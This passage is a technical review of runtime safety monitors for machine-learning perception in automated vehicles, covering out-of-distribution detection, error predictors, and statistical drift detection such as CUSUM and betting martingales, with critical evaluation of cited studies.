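A perfect OOD detector accepts the top row and rejects the bottom row. It misses an error by accepting the frog that was misclassified as a ship. It also rejects the correct answer about the bright cat, which reduces availability because the monitor's intervention interrupts useful operation.

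The boundary between the rows is also arbitrary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened their test images in three steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38. The images don't become "out of distribution" at any particular step, so whoever builds the test has to pick one, and the detector's published score depends on that choice.

Researchers mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones in 27 combinations to measure how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would miss. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate perfect detection and count how many of two networks' errors it would have rejected. Images from new classes are the most favourable case for OOD detection, because a network can't classify any of them correctly. Even with these images, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most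 tests. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or manipulated by an attacker.

On the road, the share of errors made on familiar inputs could be much larger, since most of what a car encounters is familiar. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 1 per cent of familiar frames and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 frames it makes about 1,000 errors on familiar inputs and 50 on unfamiliar ones. A flawless OOD detector would catch only those 50, which is less than 5 per cent of all the errors.

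Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch. This is hard to dispute for a monitor meant to block bad outputs, and it is easy to do with labelled test sets. But a safety case can also use an OOD detector to check whether the test evidence still applies. Once a car drives into surroundings unlike the test images, that evidence no longer covers the car's behaviour, even if the model happens to be right. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's trigger for images outside the test distribution guards against this, and an OOD detector is well suited to it. Supporting the separate claim that the component performs well enough on the road requires a monitor that predicts errors.

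### Predicting the model's own errors

Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a model is right its scope. A perfect out-of-model-scope monitor would compute

m(x) = 0 if f(x) = Ω(x), and 1 otherwise,

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the ground truth. Nobody can build this monitor for a real road, because a device that could produce Ω(x) would make the model unnecessary. Practical versions estimate m(x) from the model's confidence, its internal activity or its output. The scope belongs to one particular model, so engineers who retrain the model have to check the monitor again too.

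Confidence is the cheapest signal. A classifier gives each class a raw score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and a monitor can fire when the highest percentage is low. An alternative called the energy score uses the K raw scores z₁ to z_K directly:

S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

A low energy score means that no class has much support. With two classes, raw scores of 10 and 2 give the first class a softmax probability of 99.97 per cent, and so do raw scores of 1 and −7. The energy scores, however, are about 10 and 1. The second input resembles neither class very much, which the softmax probability does not show.

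Neither score helps when a model is confidently wrong. Object detectors can also overlook an object without producing a candidate detection, which leaves no confidence score to check. *TRIM* (2026) points out this problem and describes a monitor for lidar-based detectors that instead uses statistics of the detector's internal activity.

A model's internal activity can also look normal when the model fails. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a monitor for cases where a detector misses people. The monitor adds information from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, so that it doesn't depend only on the detector's own signals.

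A box monitor, a simple method based on internal activity, records the range of each feature across the training images and fires when a new image has a feature outside its range. Guérin and colleagues noticed that one of their networks misread 127 of its 50,000 training images. Including those images widens the ranges to cover inputs that the model gets wrong. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught slightly, from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no change in the proportion of triggers that were correct.

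Many papers describe such methods as OOD detection. Dario and colleagues would reserve that term for monitors that examine only the input, because unusual activity inside a model can come from an unusual image or from the model misreading an ordinary one. By their definition, the Mahalanobis distance is an out-of-model-scope method. Whatever it is called, a monitor meant to predict errors needs to be tested against errors.

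Other monitors learn directly from recorded errors. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared several on a network that draws a map of the surrounding lanes from a car's cameras. They counted a frame as a failure if the lanes in the map were more than half a metre out of place on average. The monitors produced these results on 4,439 frames:

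| What the monitor uses | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| How unusual the network's internal activity is | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Internal activity, with training on recorded errors | 0.78 |
| The finished map only, with training on recorded errors | 0.825 |

The best monitor used the network's confidence and properties of the map, such as the length and curvature of the lanes, whether their widths were consistent, and whether two lanes were near-duplicates. Adding the network's internal activity did not measurably improve it.

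A second network, which plans the car's path, gave a similar result. A monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, compared with 0.868 for one that used the network's internal activity. A manufacturer that buys a closed model from a supplier could therefore still build a useful error predictor for it.

The test frames came from the same collections as the training frames, so these figures don't show how the monitors perform after a shift. The lane measure covers only lanes that the network found and that matched real ones, so a frame in which the network missed a lane can count as a success. Even after the best monitor had rejected the riskiest 40 per cent of frames, 23 per cent of the rest were still failures, so the predictions were far from enough to make the map safe.

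In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) use "out of model scope" in a narrower sense. Their network locates the corners of a runway in an image from an approaching aircraft. They broke its internal activity down into 512 components, some of which respond to runway edges and markings, and built a monitor that checks whether enough of the relevant ones are active. A version that used only 34 components scored 0.96. The out-of-scope images contained no runway corners, so the test shows that the monitor can recognise whether a runway is in view. It does not show that the monitor can detect when the network misplaces the corners of a visible runway, which is the error that would mislead a pilot. The method's strength is that an engineer can look up which features were missing when the monitor fired.

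The kinds of monitor described so far can run in sequence. Dario and colleagues put the ODD and OOD monitors before the model and the error predictor after it. The measured performance of this arrangement is discussed with the tests of whole systems.

### Training a monitor on degraded images

Training an error predictor requires examples of errors, but a good model makes few. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) produce them by degrading images until the model fails. The work comes from the group behind transfer assurance and supplies a method for the monitor-building step of that approach. Picardi and colleagues had earlier suggested using a moisture sensor to lower the estimate of a road-sign reader's accuracy as fog thickened. Vardal and colleagues estimate the effect from the image itself, so the monitor does not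 have to identify whether fog, spray or a greasy lens is responsible.

Their model reads speed-limit signs from 30 to 120 km/h in images of 32 by 32 pixels. It was right on 98 per cent of 4,110 test images from a public German collection. They then simulated haze by mixing every pixel with a single fog colour:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where x is the original pixel, C is the colour of the fog and ε is its strength, from 0 for none to 1 for a blank image. Take a dark digit with a brightness of 40 on a pale background of 240, and fog with a brightness of 200. At ε = 0.4 the digit becomes 104 and the background 224, so the contrast between them falls from 200 to 120. At ε = 0.8 it falls to 40. For blur, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

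They chose five levels of haze and five of blur, with "none" as one of the levels. After inspecting the results, they reduced the maximum haze to 0.8 and the maximum blur to 0.6 to avoid unrealistic images. Applying all 25 combinations to each of the 4,110 images produced 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total.

Next they ran the sign reader on each dataset and used its accuracy to assign the dataset to one of three operating modes:

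| Accuracy of the sign reader | Operating mode | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | Normal driving | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limited top speed, which gives the car more time to collect images | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

Vardal and colleagues gave every image the label of its dataset. They then trained a second neural network on 82,200 of the labelled images to predict the mode from the image alone. It predicted the mode correctly for 92 per cent of the remaining 20,550. On a car, this network would receive each image at the same time as the sign reader and could trigger a lower speed or a stop without identifying the sign.

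They describe these as initial experiments, and the 92 per cent accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Since 15 of the 25 datasets belong to the normal mode, a monitor that always answered "normal" would be right 60 per cent of the time but provide no protection. Overall accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, although labelling a "stop" image as normal is much more dangerous than the reverse. Only 12 per cent of the images are in the stop mode, so a monitor could fail to recognise most of them and still have an overall error rate of 8 per cent.

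Vardal and colleagues probably made the task easier by shuffling the images within each mode before splitting them into training and test sets. Versions of the same photograph appear to have landed in both sets. Each photograph in the normal mode has 15 versions, so nearly every version in the test set would have had several others in the training set. A car on a new road would encounter scenes with no versions in the training set. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem with their landing images by keeping all pictures of one runway in the same set.

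A third weakness is that the labels describe the dataset, not the individual image. If the sign reader is right on 72 per cent of a dataset, the monitor learns to label all the images "normal", including the 28 per cent that were misread. In effect it is an ODD monitor whose limits come from measured accuracy instead of an engineer's judgement. This is an improvement on guessing the limits, but it doesn't predict whether the sign in front of the car has been misread. The thresholds of 70 and 40 per cent are also illustrations, and a real safety case would have to justify a normal mode in which nearly a third of signs could be misread.

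The experiment does not show how the monitor would respond to snow, glare or a sticker on the sign, because it used only haze and blur in both training and testing. Each added kind of degradation multiplies the number of images needed, and six kinds at five levels each would give 15,625 combinations and about 64 million images. Vardal and colleagues also applied haze and blur evenly across each image, and they list uneven, realistic degradation as future work.

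Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, also link conditions to errors, but they replace the second neural network with rules that people can read. Their inputs are the weather, the type of scene, the time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. The method groups similar driving conditions and gives each group a fuzzy rule, which allows an image to belong to the group to some degree.

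It produced ten groups from 6,127 labelled road images and classed two as unreliable for a standard object detector. One contained very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained images of overcast city streets by day with a particular combination of brightness, contrast and clearness. The researchers could copy these conditions directly into an ODD as exclusions.

The rules caught few errors when used as a monitor within that ODD. They correctly flagged missed objects in fewer than 2 per cent of the test frames and failed to flag them in about 40 per cent. When they raised an alarm, they were right only slightly more than half the time. A monitor that raised alarms at random caught errors in 20 per cent of frames, but it also raised false alarms in 24 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the rules.

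In a second test, which counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead, the rules caught none. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to having already excluded the unreliable conditions, which left little for the monitor to improve. This is plausible for the collision test, where dangerous misses were rare, but it doesn't explain the first result, since the detector was still missing objects in roughly two frames out of five. The rules look more useful for drafting an ODD than for catching errors inside it.

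### Checks against other sensors, time, maps and physics

A monitor can sometimes detect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a safety case that rests on the assumption that a car will rarely report a speed-limit sign that isn't there. A 30 mph sign is very unlikely on a British motorway, so if GPS places the car on a motorway and the sign reader reports 30 mph, the monitor can count a false detection, even though nobody has labelled the image.

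This check can catch an error whether it comes from spray on the lens, a damaged sign or a defect in the model, even if the input looks entirely familiar. A check against an up-to-date map can also reveal some concept shifts, such as a lowered default speed limit.

However, the check only catches implausible answers. It cannot catch the sign reader mistaking a 60 for a 50 on a motorway with variable limits, because both values are plausible there. If the reader misses a sign altogether, there is nothing to check. The monitor can also be wrong, for example when the camera reads a genuine 30 mph sign on a road beside the motorway, or when the GPS position is slightly off. The safety case therefore has to include the accuracy of the map and the position among its assumptions.

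A monitor can also check whether detections are physically plausible over time. A pedestrian cannot vanish or jump across the street between two frames, so if the box around a person does either, something in the sensing system has probably failed. Picardi and colleagues suggest using such inconsistencies to estimate a detector's error rates while it runs. The monitor needs to allow for objects that block the view, such as a parked van that a person walks behind. It also cannot catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame, because the detections then show no inconsistency.

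A second sensor can help with such a miss if it fails for different reasons. A laser sensor can register an obstacle that the camera model overlooked, but it may not be able to identify it. Ferreira and colleagues note that an emergency braking system might need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle. Stopping for every laser return would avoid the error of ignoring an obstacle the laser detected, but it would make the car impractical for transport.

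Sensors that share a weakness are poor checks on one another. Picardi and colleagues describe an agricultural drone whose camera has six channels, each recording a different band of light and analysed separately. Development tests might show that when channels 1, 3 and 4 all predict a certain outcome, channel 2 agrees with probability 0.98. A fault in channel 2 would lower that figure, but dirt on the shared lens could cause the same error in all six channels, so they would still agree.

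Channel 2 disagrees on 2 per cent of frames even when all the equipment is working. At ten frames a second, that averages one disagreement every five seconds, so triggering on each one would make the drone unusable. A rise from 2 to 6 per cent could indicate real trouble, but it can't be detected from a single frame.

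## Detecting a shift that builds up over time

If the drone's channels begin to disagree on 6 per cent of frames instead of 2, the change can't be detected from a single frame, but a thousand frames will include about 60 disagreements instead of the usual 20. Monitors for this kind of change therefore gather evidence from many observations, on one vehicle or across a fleet. Their designers have to decide how much evidence to wait for, and how to keep checking it without eventually raising a false trigger by chance.

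### Comparing a recent window with reference data

The simplest approach is to compare recent data with the data from development. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a monitor for classifiers. During development, engineers store the distribution of the input features for each class. In operation, the system collects recent inputs in a buffer and measures how far their distribution is from the stored one. A car continues driving if the distance is small and asks the driver to take over if it is large.

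One of the distances they tried is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance,

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of values at or below x. Suppose 30 per cent of the reference images have a brightness of 80 or less, but 55 per cent of the recent images do. If the gap is no wider at any other brightness, D is 0.25.

Aslansefat and colleagues wanted to use such distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy without ground truth. Their preliminary tests used small artificial datasets and simulated network traffic. On one artificial dataset, two of the five distances substantially overestimated a simple classifier's accuracy. In a self-driving car, an overestimate would keep the car driving when it should hand over control.

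A window test also has to run repeatedly. Suppose a car tests each hour of data at the usual 5 per cent significance level, which allows a false trigger in 5 per cent of tests when nothing has changed. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in 24 hours is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. Within a week, a false trigger is almost certain. A stricter level of 0.1 per cent would reduce the rate to one per 1,000 hours per car on average, but a fleet of 100 cars would still produce one every ten hours.

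Engineers can instead set the threshold for a whole period of operation. Leong (2026) did this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* for four models that screen requests to a language model for harmful content. Leong ran a KS monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 distances. Such a threshold is valid only for streams about as long as the ones used to set it, and with 50 streams it depends on the two or three largest distances.

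Leong then tested the monitor in 800 cases, which combined the four classifiers with five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions. Each case began with 500 harmless requests, followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. The monitor raised an alarm at some point in all 800. Leong counted 694 of them (86.8 per cent) as valid detections, because the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift stayed quiet. The other 106 were all false triggers. In 68 cases the alarm came before the shift, in 45 the matching stream also raised an alarm, and 7 cases had both problems.

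The valid alarms came quickly, about 40 requests after the shift with a window of 100 and about 46 with a window of 200. But a sudden change from harmless to mostly harmful requests is easy to detect, and the test measured changes in the classifiers' scores, not in their accuracy. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how well the monitor would detect slow deterioration.

The reference data has to include the ordinary variety of operation, or the monitor will flag that variety as a shift. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless requests with a mixture that included computer code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. A car company that took its reference data from weekday commuting could expect similar false alarms at weekends.

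### The cumulative sum

A window test discards everything older than the window, so a small but persistent change may never produce a distance large enough to raise an alarm. The cumulative-sum algorithm (CUSUM), published by E. S. Page in 1954, instead keeps a running total of the evidence of a change.

It suits the object classifier from the earlier sections, whose safety case assumes 0.1 encounters an hour with a certain class of object. Suppose the engineers want to know whether the rate has doubled to 0.2. If encounters occur independently at a steady rate, an hour with n encounters is 2ⁿ × e^(−0.1) times as likely under the doubled rate as under the old one. The logarithm of that ratio is n ln 2 − 0.1. Each encounter therefore adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the evidence for doubling, and each hour subtracts 0.1. The rule is

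Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + nₜ ln 2 − 0.1),

and the monitor raises a trigger when S reaches a threshold. The following example uses a threshold of 2 to keep it short:

| Hour | Encounters | Change in the sum | Sum at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0 | None, because it is already at zero | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.69 − 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 5–13 | 0 | −0.10 an hour until it reaches zero | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | +0.69 − 0.10 | 0.59 |
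| 15–16 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.39 |
| 17 | 1 | +0.69 − 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 18–20 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.69 |
| 21 | 1 | +0.69 − 0.10 | 1.28 |
| 22 | 1 | +0.69 − 0.10 | 1.87 |
| 23–24 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 1 | +0.69 − 0.10 | 2.27: trigger |

The single encounter in hour 4 has no lasting effect. The five encounters between hours 14 and 25 raise the sum faster than the hourly deduction lowers it, even though no hour in that stretch is unusual on its own.

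At the old rate, the sum tends to fall by about 0.03 an hour (0.1 × 0.69 − 0.1). At the doubled rate, it tends to rise by about 0.04. The floor at zero matters because a shift can begin after a long normal period. Without the floor, the sum would fall to about −15 over 500 normal hours, then take roughly 400 hours at the doubled rate to return to zero.

CUSUM is most sensitive to the change it is designed to detect. With these settings, the sum tends to rise only if the true rate exceeds 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.144 an hour. After a lasting increase of 30 per cent, the sum would still tend to fall, and the monitor would fire only on a chance run of encounters. To detect smaller increases, engineers have to choose a smaller alternative rate or run several sums in parallel.

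The example also assumes that the car counts encounters correctly. The classifier described earlier produces more false detections than there are real encounters. With that classifier, each detection would add 0.08 to the sum, and after a doubling the sum would rise less than a tenth as fast as in the ideal case. Counting errors can therefore make the monitor too slow to be useful, even if its threshold is correct.

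Leong compared CUSUM with the KS window test by simulating streams in which a constant share of the scores came from a shifted distribution. The KS test, with a window of 100, needed a share of 20 per cent to detect at least 80 per cent of the shifts. CUSUM reached that rate with a share of 4 per cent, although it took about 930 observations. At 12 per cent, CUSUM detected every shift after about 88 observations, while the KS test detected 55 per cent of them after about 1,421. Leong drew the scores from an idealised bell curve and used only 20 shifted streams for each share, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap.

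### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Classic CUSUM requires the engineer to know the probability distribution of the data before the change and to specify one for after it. A newer family of methods, called testing by betting, relaxes both requirements.

A test for gradual shift can be described as a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, stakes part of it on outcomes that a shift would make more common. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and no strategy can make money on average, so steady growth in the gambler's wealth is evidence of a change. Mathematicians call the wealth in such a fair game a martingale.

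In the encounter example, the gambler's wealth doubles with each encounter and is multiplied by e^(−0.1), about 0.905, each hour. These effects cancel out on average at the old encounter rate, but the wealth tends to grow at the doubled rate.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with one unit has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α units. A monitor that triggers at 20 units therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false trigger over its entire life, no matter how often somebody checks it. A separate test each hour would instead carry a new 5 per cent risk of a false trigger every time.

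The CUSUM sum is the logarithm of this wealth, except that the gambler starts again with one unit whenever the wealth falls below one. In the table, a gambler who restarted just before hour 14 has 9.6 units by hour 25, while one who began in hour 1 and never restarted has 5.3 because of losses in the quiet hours.

Restarting makes detection faster after a long normal period but weakens the guarantee, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually trigger by chance. The guarantee then applies to the average run length, which is the expected time between false triggers when nothing has changed. If the trigger level is 1/α units, the average run length is at least 1/α observations. The threshold of 2 in the example corresponds to e², or 7.4 units, so it guarantees an average run length of only 7.4 hours. A real monitor would need a much higher threshold and would therefore detect shifts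 more slowly.

When engineers don't know the probabilities before the change, they can use a conformal test martingale, which needs only a set of reference scores. The monitor ranks each new score among them and calculates a p-value, roughly the share of reference scores that are at least as extreme. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the gambler can bet on extreme ranks at known odds. Leong's version multiplies the wealth by

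0.3 × p^(−0.7)

after each observation. A score among the most extreme 1 per cent multiplies it by 7.5, and a score with a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. Averaged over all possible p-values, the factor is exactly 1, which makes the bet fair.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the reference and new scores would be equally likely in any order if nothing had changed. Successive video frames badly violate this assumption, because one frame of a dark tunnel follows another. A car's monitor would therefore have to use widely spaced frames or one summary per trip. Leong's monitor also reuses the same reference scores for every observation, and Leong does not prove that the guarantee holds with this reuse.

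In Leong's tests, the martingale monitor raised false alarms on at most 1 per cent of streams for each of the four classifiers, compared with 2 to 9.5 per cent for the KS monitor. Those streams were scores drawn from the reference set itself, which made the task easier. The martingale monitor raised fewer false alarms largely because it was less sensitive. When a fifth of the scores came from the shifted data, it detected 13 and 30 per cent of the shifts for the two largest classifiers, while the KS monitor detected 97 and 100 per cent.

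In October 2026, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, presented a more flexible monitor that learns what to bet on. At each step it guesses when the data changed and trains a small classifier to distinguish observations before that point from later ones. It then uses the classifier to score the next observation. The return on the bet is

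rₜ = fₜ(Xₜ) − average of fₜ over the calibration set,

where Xₜ is the new observation, fₜ is the classifier's score, and the calibration set is a sample from before any change. The total wealth follows

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ),

where λ is the size of the stake. The added 1 is a new unit that the gambler stakes at every step, in case the change begins then.

Suppose fₜ gives the new image a score of 0.9, and the calibration images average 0.4. The return is the difference, 0.5, so a stake of 0.5 increases the wealth by 25 per cent. If the data have not changed, new images score no higher than calibration images on average, so the wealth is not expected to grow.

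This monitor can change its hypothesis any number of times and still control false triggers, provided that it chooses fₜ before the new observation arrives and without using the calibration set. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit of a very large calibration set. In their experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough. The proof also assumes independent observations, so correlated video frames remain a problem.

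They tested the method on three kinds of data:

- Restaurant reviews, in which the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent.
- Bird photographs, in which yellow bills rose from 17 to 64 per cent or white crowns from 30 to 95 per cent.
- Clinical notes that an AI system drafted and clinicians edited, from the 60 days before and after a known update to the system.

At the same average run length, the monitors that learned what to watch generally detected the shifts faster than those with a fixed measure. In the reviews, the fastest monitor had a language model propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. For the clinical notes, monitors that used embeddings (numerical summaries of the whole text) were faster, because the update had changed the notes' overall structure. But the hospital's staff found the questions more useful, because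 they could see from them what had changed.

One of the fixed monitors was designed for the true shift, with example texts about ambience to define what it should look for, but it was still slow to detect the shift in the reviews. Engineers who derive monitors from a safety case can likewise identify the right condition and still measure it badly. A monitor that learns its own measure could run alongside the derived ones. However, Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly the monitors detected a change, not whether the change did any harm.

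### Detecting only harmful shifts

A monitor can ignore benign shifts if it bets on the model's errors instead of its inputs. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for systems that receive the correct answer after each decision. Some components meet this condition. For example, a few seconds after a car predicts a cyclist's path, it can measure the path the cyclist took.

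Let zᵢ be the loss on decision i, between 0 and 1, and let ε be the highest expected loss that the safety case permits. The gambler's wealth after t decisions is the product

Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)),

where the gambler chooses each stake λᵢ from earlier results only. If the expected loss never exceeds ε, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This holds for any kind of shift, sudden or gradual, in the inputs or in the correct answers.

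Suppose ε is 0.07, the stake is always 2, and each decision is scored 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Each error multiplies the wealth by 2.86 and each correct decision by 0.86. If the error rate jumps to 15 per cent at the start of monitoring, the wealth typically takes a little more than 100 decisions to reach 20 units.

However, the same monitor is very slow to detect a shift after a long period of good performance. After 1,000 decisions at an error rate of 5 per cent, the wealth is so small that it would need about 3,000 decisions at 15 per cent to reach 20. Smaller stakes during good periods can reduce this delay. Restarting, as in CUSUM, avoids it, but the guarantee is then on the average run length instead.

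Correct answers for every decision are rarely available for a vision system, but staff can label a few images. Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of a harmful shift appeared earlier, combine a small labelled sample with many unlabelled inputs. An auxiliary model supplies provisional labels for all of them, and the human labels reveal how far the provisional ones distort the error rate. For example:

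1. On 2,000 unlabelled images, the provisional labels imply an error rate of 8 per cent.
2. On 100 images that people have labelled, the provisional labels imply 6 errors, but the true number is 10.
3. The provisional labels therefore understate the error rate by about 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 12 per cent.

A poor auxiliary model makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the running average loss and an upper bound on the original loss R₀. It triggers when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that the monitor ever triggers falsely, without assuming anything about the shift or the quality of the auxiliary model.

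They assume that the labelled images are a random sample from each period. A company that labelled only the images before an emergency stop would overestimate its error rate. The original test set also has to be large. With 1,000 labelled test images and a 2.5 per cent chance that the bound is wrong, a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the upper bound on R₀ 4.3 percentage points above the measured error, more than twice a tolerance of 2 points. Zhang and colleagues use a different bound to reduce this margin, but no method can detect a 2-point rise if the original error rate is uncertain by 4 points.

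The method of Amoukou and colleagues (2024) needs no labels during operation. According to the summary in Solozobov (2026), *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, it trains an error estimator and uses its output in place of the true error. The error predictors in the previous section could serve as this estimator. The method's guarantee on false triggers depends on the calibration assumptions mentioned earlier, and Zhang and colleagues add that methods without labels typically need many samples. If a shift made the estimator miss the model's errors, the monitor would also fail to raise an alarm.

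Prinster and colleagues (2025) use weighted conformal martingales, which adjust the definition of "nothing has changed" by giving more weight to reference examples that resemble the current inputs. If a fleet starts driving more at night, night-time examples count for more, and the change in lighting alone does not make the martingale grow. Solozobov says that the method adapts to mild covariate shifts while detecting harmful ones, and that it can attribute a harmful shift to a changed relation between inputs and answers or to an extreme change in the inputs.

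The weights have to be accurate, which is difficult for images and text. Leong estimated similar weights to keep a classifier's uncertainty estimates reliable after a shift. For three of the four classifiers, the inputs had so many dimensions that the estimator could separate old data from new perfectly. It therefore gave every old example the same minimum weight, and the weighting had almost no effect. Reducing the data to 32 dimensions solved most of the problem for two of those classifiers on the one kind of shift Leong tried.

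The four methods make these demands:

| Method | Correct answers needed in operation | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timans and colleagues | One for every decision | The loss lies between 0 and 1 | A limit on the chance of ever raising a trigger while the expected loss stays within ε |
| Zhang and colleagues | A small random sample in each period | The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the sample represents the period | A limit on the chance of ever raising a trigger while the running average loss stays within R₀ + ε |
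| Amoukou and colleagues | None | The calibration on which the estimated errors depend still holds | A limit on false triggers if the assumption is true |
| Prinster and colleagues | Needed to recognise a concept shift | The weights describe the change in inputs accurately | A limit on false triggers while the inputs change only as the weights describe |

Zhang and colleagues' method is probably the most practical of the four for a safety case about a fleet's vision system. It replaces an assumption that engineers can't easily check with a recurring cost they can budget for. Its main weakness is still that the running average responds slowly to sudden failures.

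### The limit without correct answers

Nguyen and colleagues explain why methods without labels need such assumptions. They prove that the loss of accuracy caused by a shift is

Δ = average over the original data of (r − 1) × ℓ,

where r is how many times more common a case becomes after the shift, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Cases that the model gets right contribute nothing, however much their frequency changes. The loss depends only on whether the cases that the model gets wrong become more common.

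Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian detector always misses people with umbrellas and finds everybody else:

| | Before | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with umbrellas (missed) | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| People with backpacks (found) | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Everybody else (found) | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Share of people missed | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Both shifts move 5 per cent of the pedestrians from one group to another, so a monitor that measures only the size of the change gives them the same score. Shift A doubles the number of missed pedestrians, while shift B is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no statistic computed without labels can show whether the inputs have shifted towards cases the model gets wrong.

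Engineers often know some of the model's weaknesses from labelled tests. If they found the problem with umbrellas this way, a monitor could count umbrellas. But this works only if the old pattern of errors still holds after the shift, and it cannot help with weaknesses that the tests missed. The limit therefore applies to what a monitor can detect without an assumption that connects the inputs to the errors.

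A monitor that has no access to labels cannot detect a pure concept shift. Nguyen and colleagues changed the correct answers in ten datasets but left the inputs unchanged. The model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the datasets their detector scored almost the same as it did with no shift. On the tenth, the detector responded because their sampling had slightly altered the inputs. Solozobov got the same result with records of 1.37 million loans, where none of four label-free measures changed at all.

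Where a shift does affect the inputs, a second signal can help separate harmful changes from benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues' detector briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict the model's own answers on a new batch of data while still answering correctly on a small labelled set of old examples. If the new batch resembles the old examples, these goals conflict and performance on the old examples falls. If the batch is different, retraining can achieve both. Good performance on the old examples after retraining therefore indicates a shift, but not whether the shift is harmful.

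They added a check on the model's average confidence and raised an alarm only if the retraining test fired and confidence had also dropped. Across seven benign shifts, the average share of tests that correctly raised no alarm rose from 50 to 83 per cent. Across eight harmful shifts, the detection rate fell only from 80 to 77 per cent. The combination failed on a benign shift in bank-marketing data, where it raised no alarm in just 23 per cent of tests, because the model's confidence had fallen without much loss of accuracy.

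Their detailed results also include the confidence check on its own, which may be the better choice where a missed shift is worse than a false trigger:

| Condition for an alarm | Silent on benign shifts | Detects harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining test fires | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Confidence drops | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Requiring both signals made the detector raise slightly fewer alarms on benign shifts but miss a fifth of the harmful ones. The confidence check would also miss a shift that left the model confident while it made more errors. These models were for tabular data, and a vision system's confidence may behave differently.

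Whether a shift is benign also depends on the tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues counted a shift as benign if it reduced accuracy by at most about 4.8 percentage points. Four of their seven benign shifts reduced it by between 2.8 and 4.5 points. Under a safety case with a tolerance of 2 points, those four shifts would be harmful, and a detector that raised no alarm would have missed them.

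## Setting the trigger threshold

A tolerance defines which shifts count as harmful, but a monitor produces only a score, so somebody has to choose the score at which it triggers. A more sensitive setting catches more harmful shifts but also raises more false triggers. Error percentages from a test set are a poor guide to the choice, because they don't account for how often the monitor makes a decision or how rarely a harmful shift occurs.

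### Exposure and base rates

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even if it wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal frames, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour.

Real monitors can be much worse than that. *TRIM*, the monitor for lidar-based detectors, is designed to flag frames in which the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car. To catch half of those frames, it also has to flag 24 per cent of the frames without a miss. This false alarm rate rises to 64 per cent if the monitor is set to catch 90 per cent of the misses, and to 76 per cent if it is set to catch 95 per cent. The test recordings have two labelled frames a second, and about 85 per cent of the frames contain no miss. Even the setting that catches only half the errors would therefore raise nearly 1,500 false alarms an hour.

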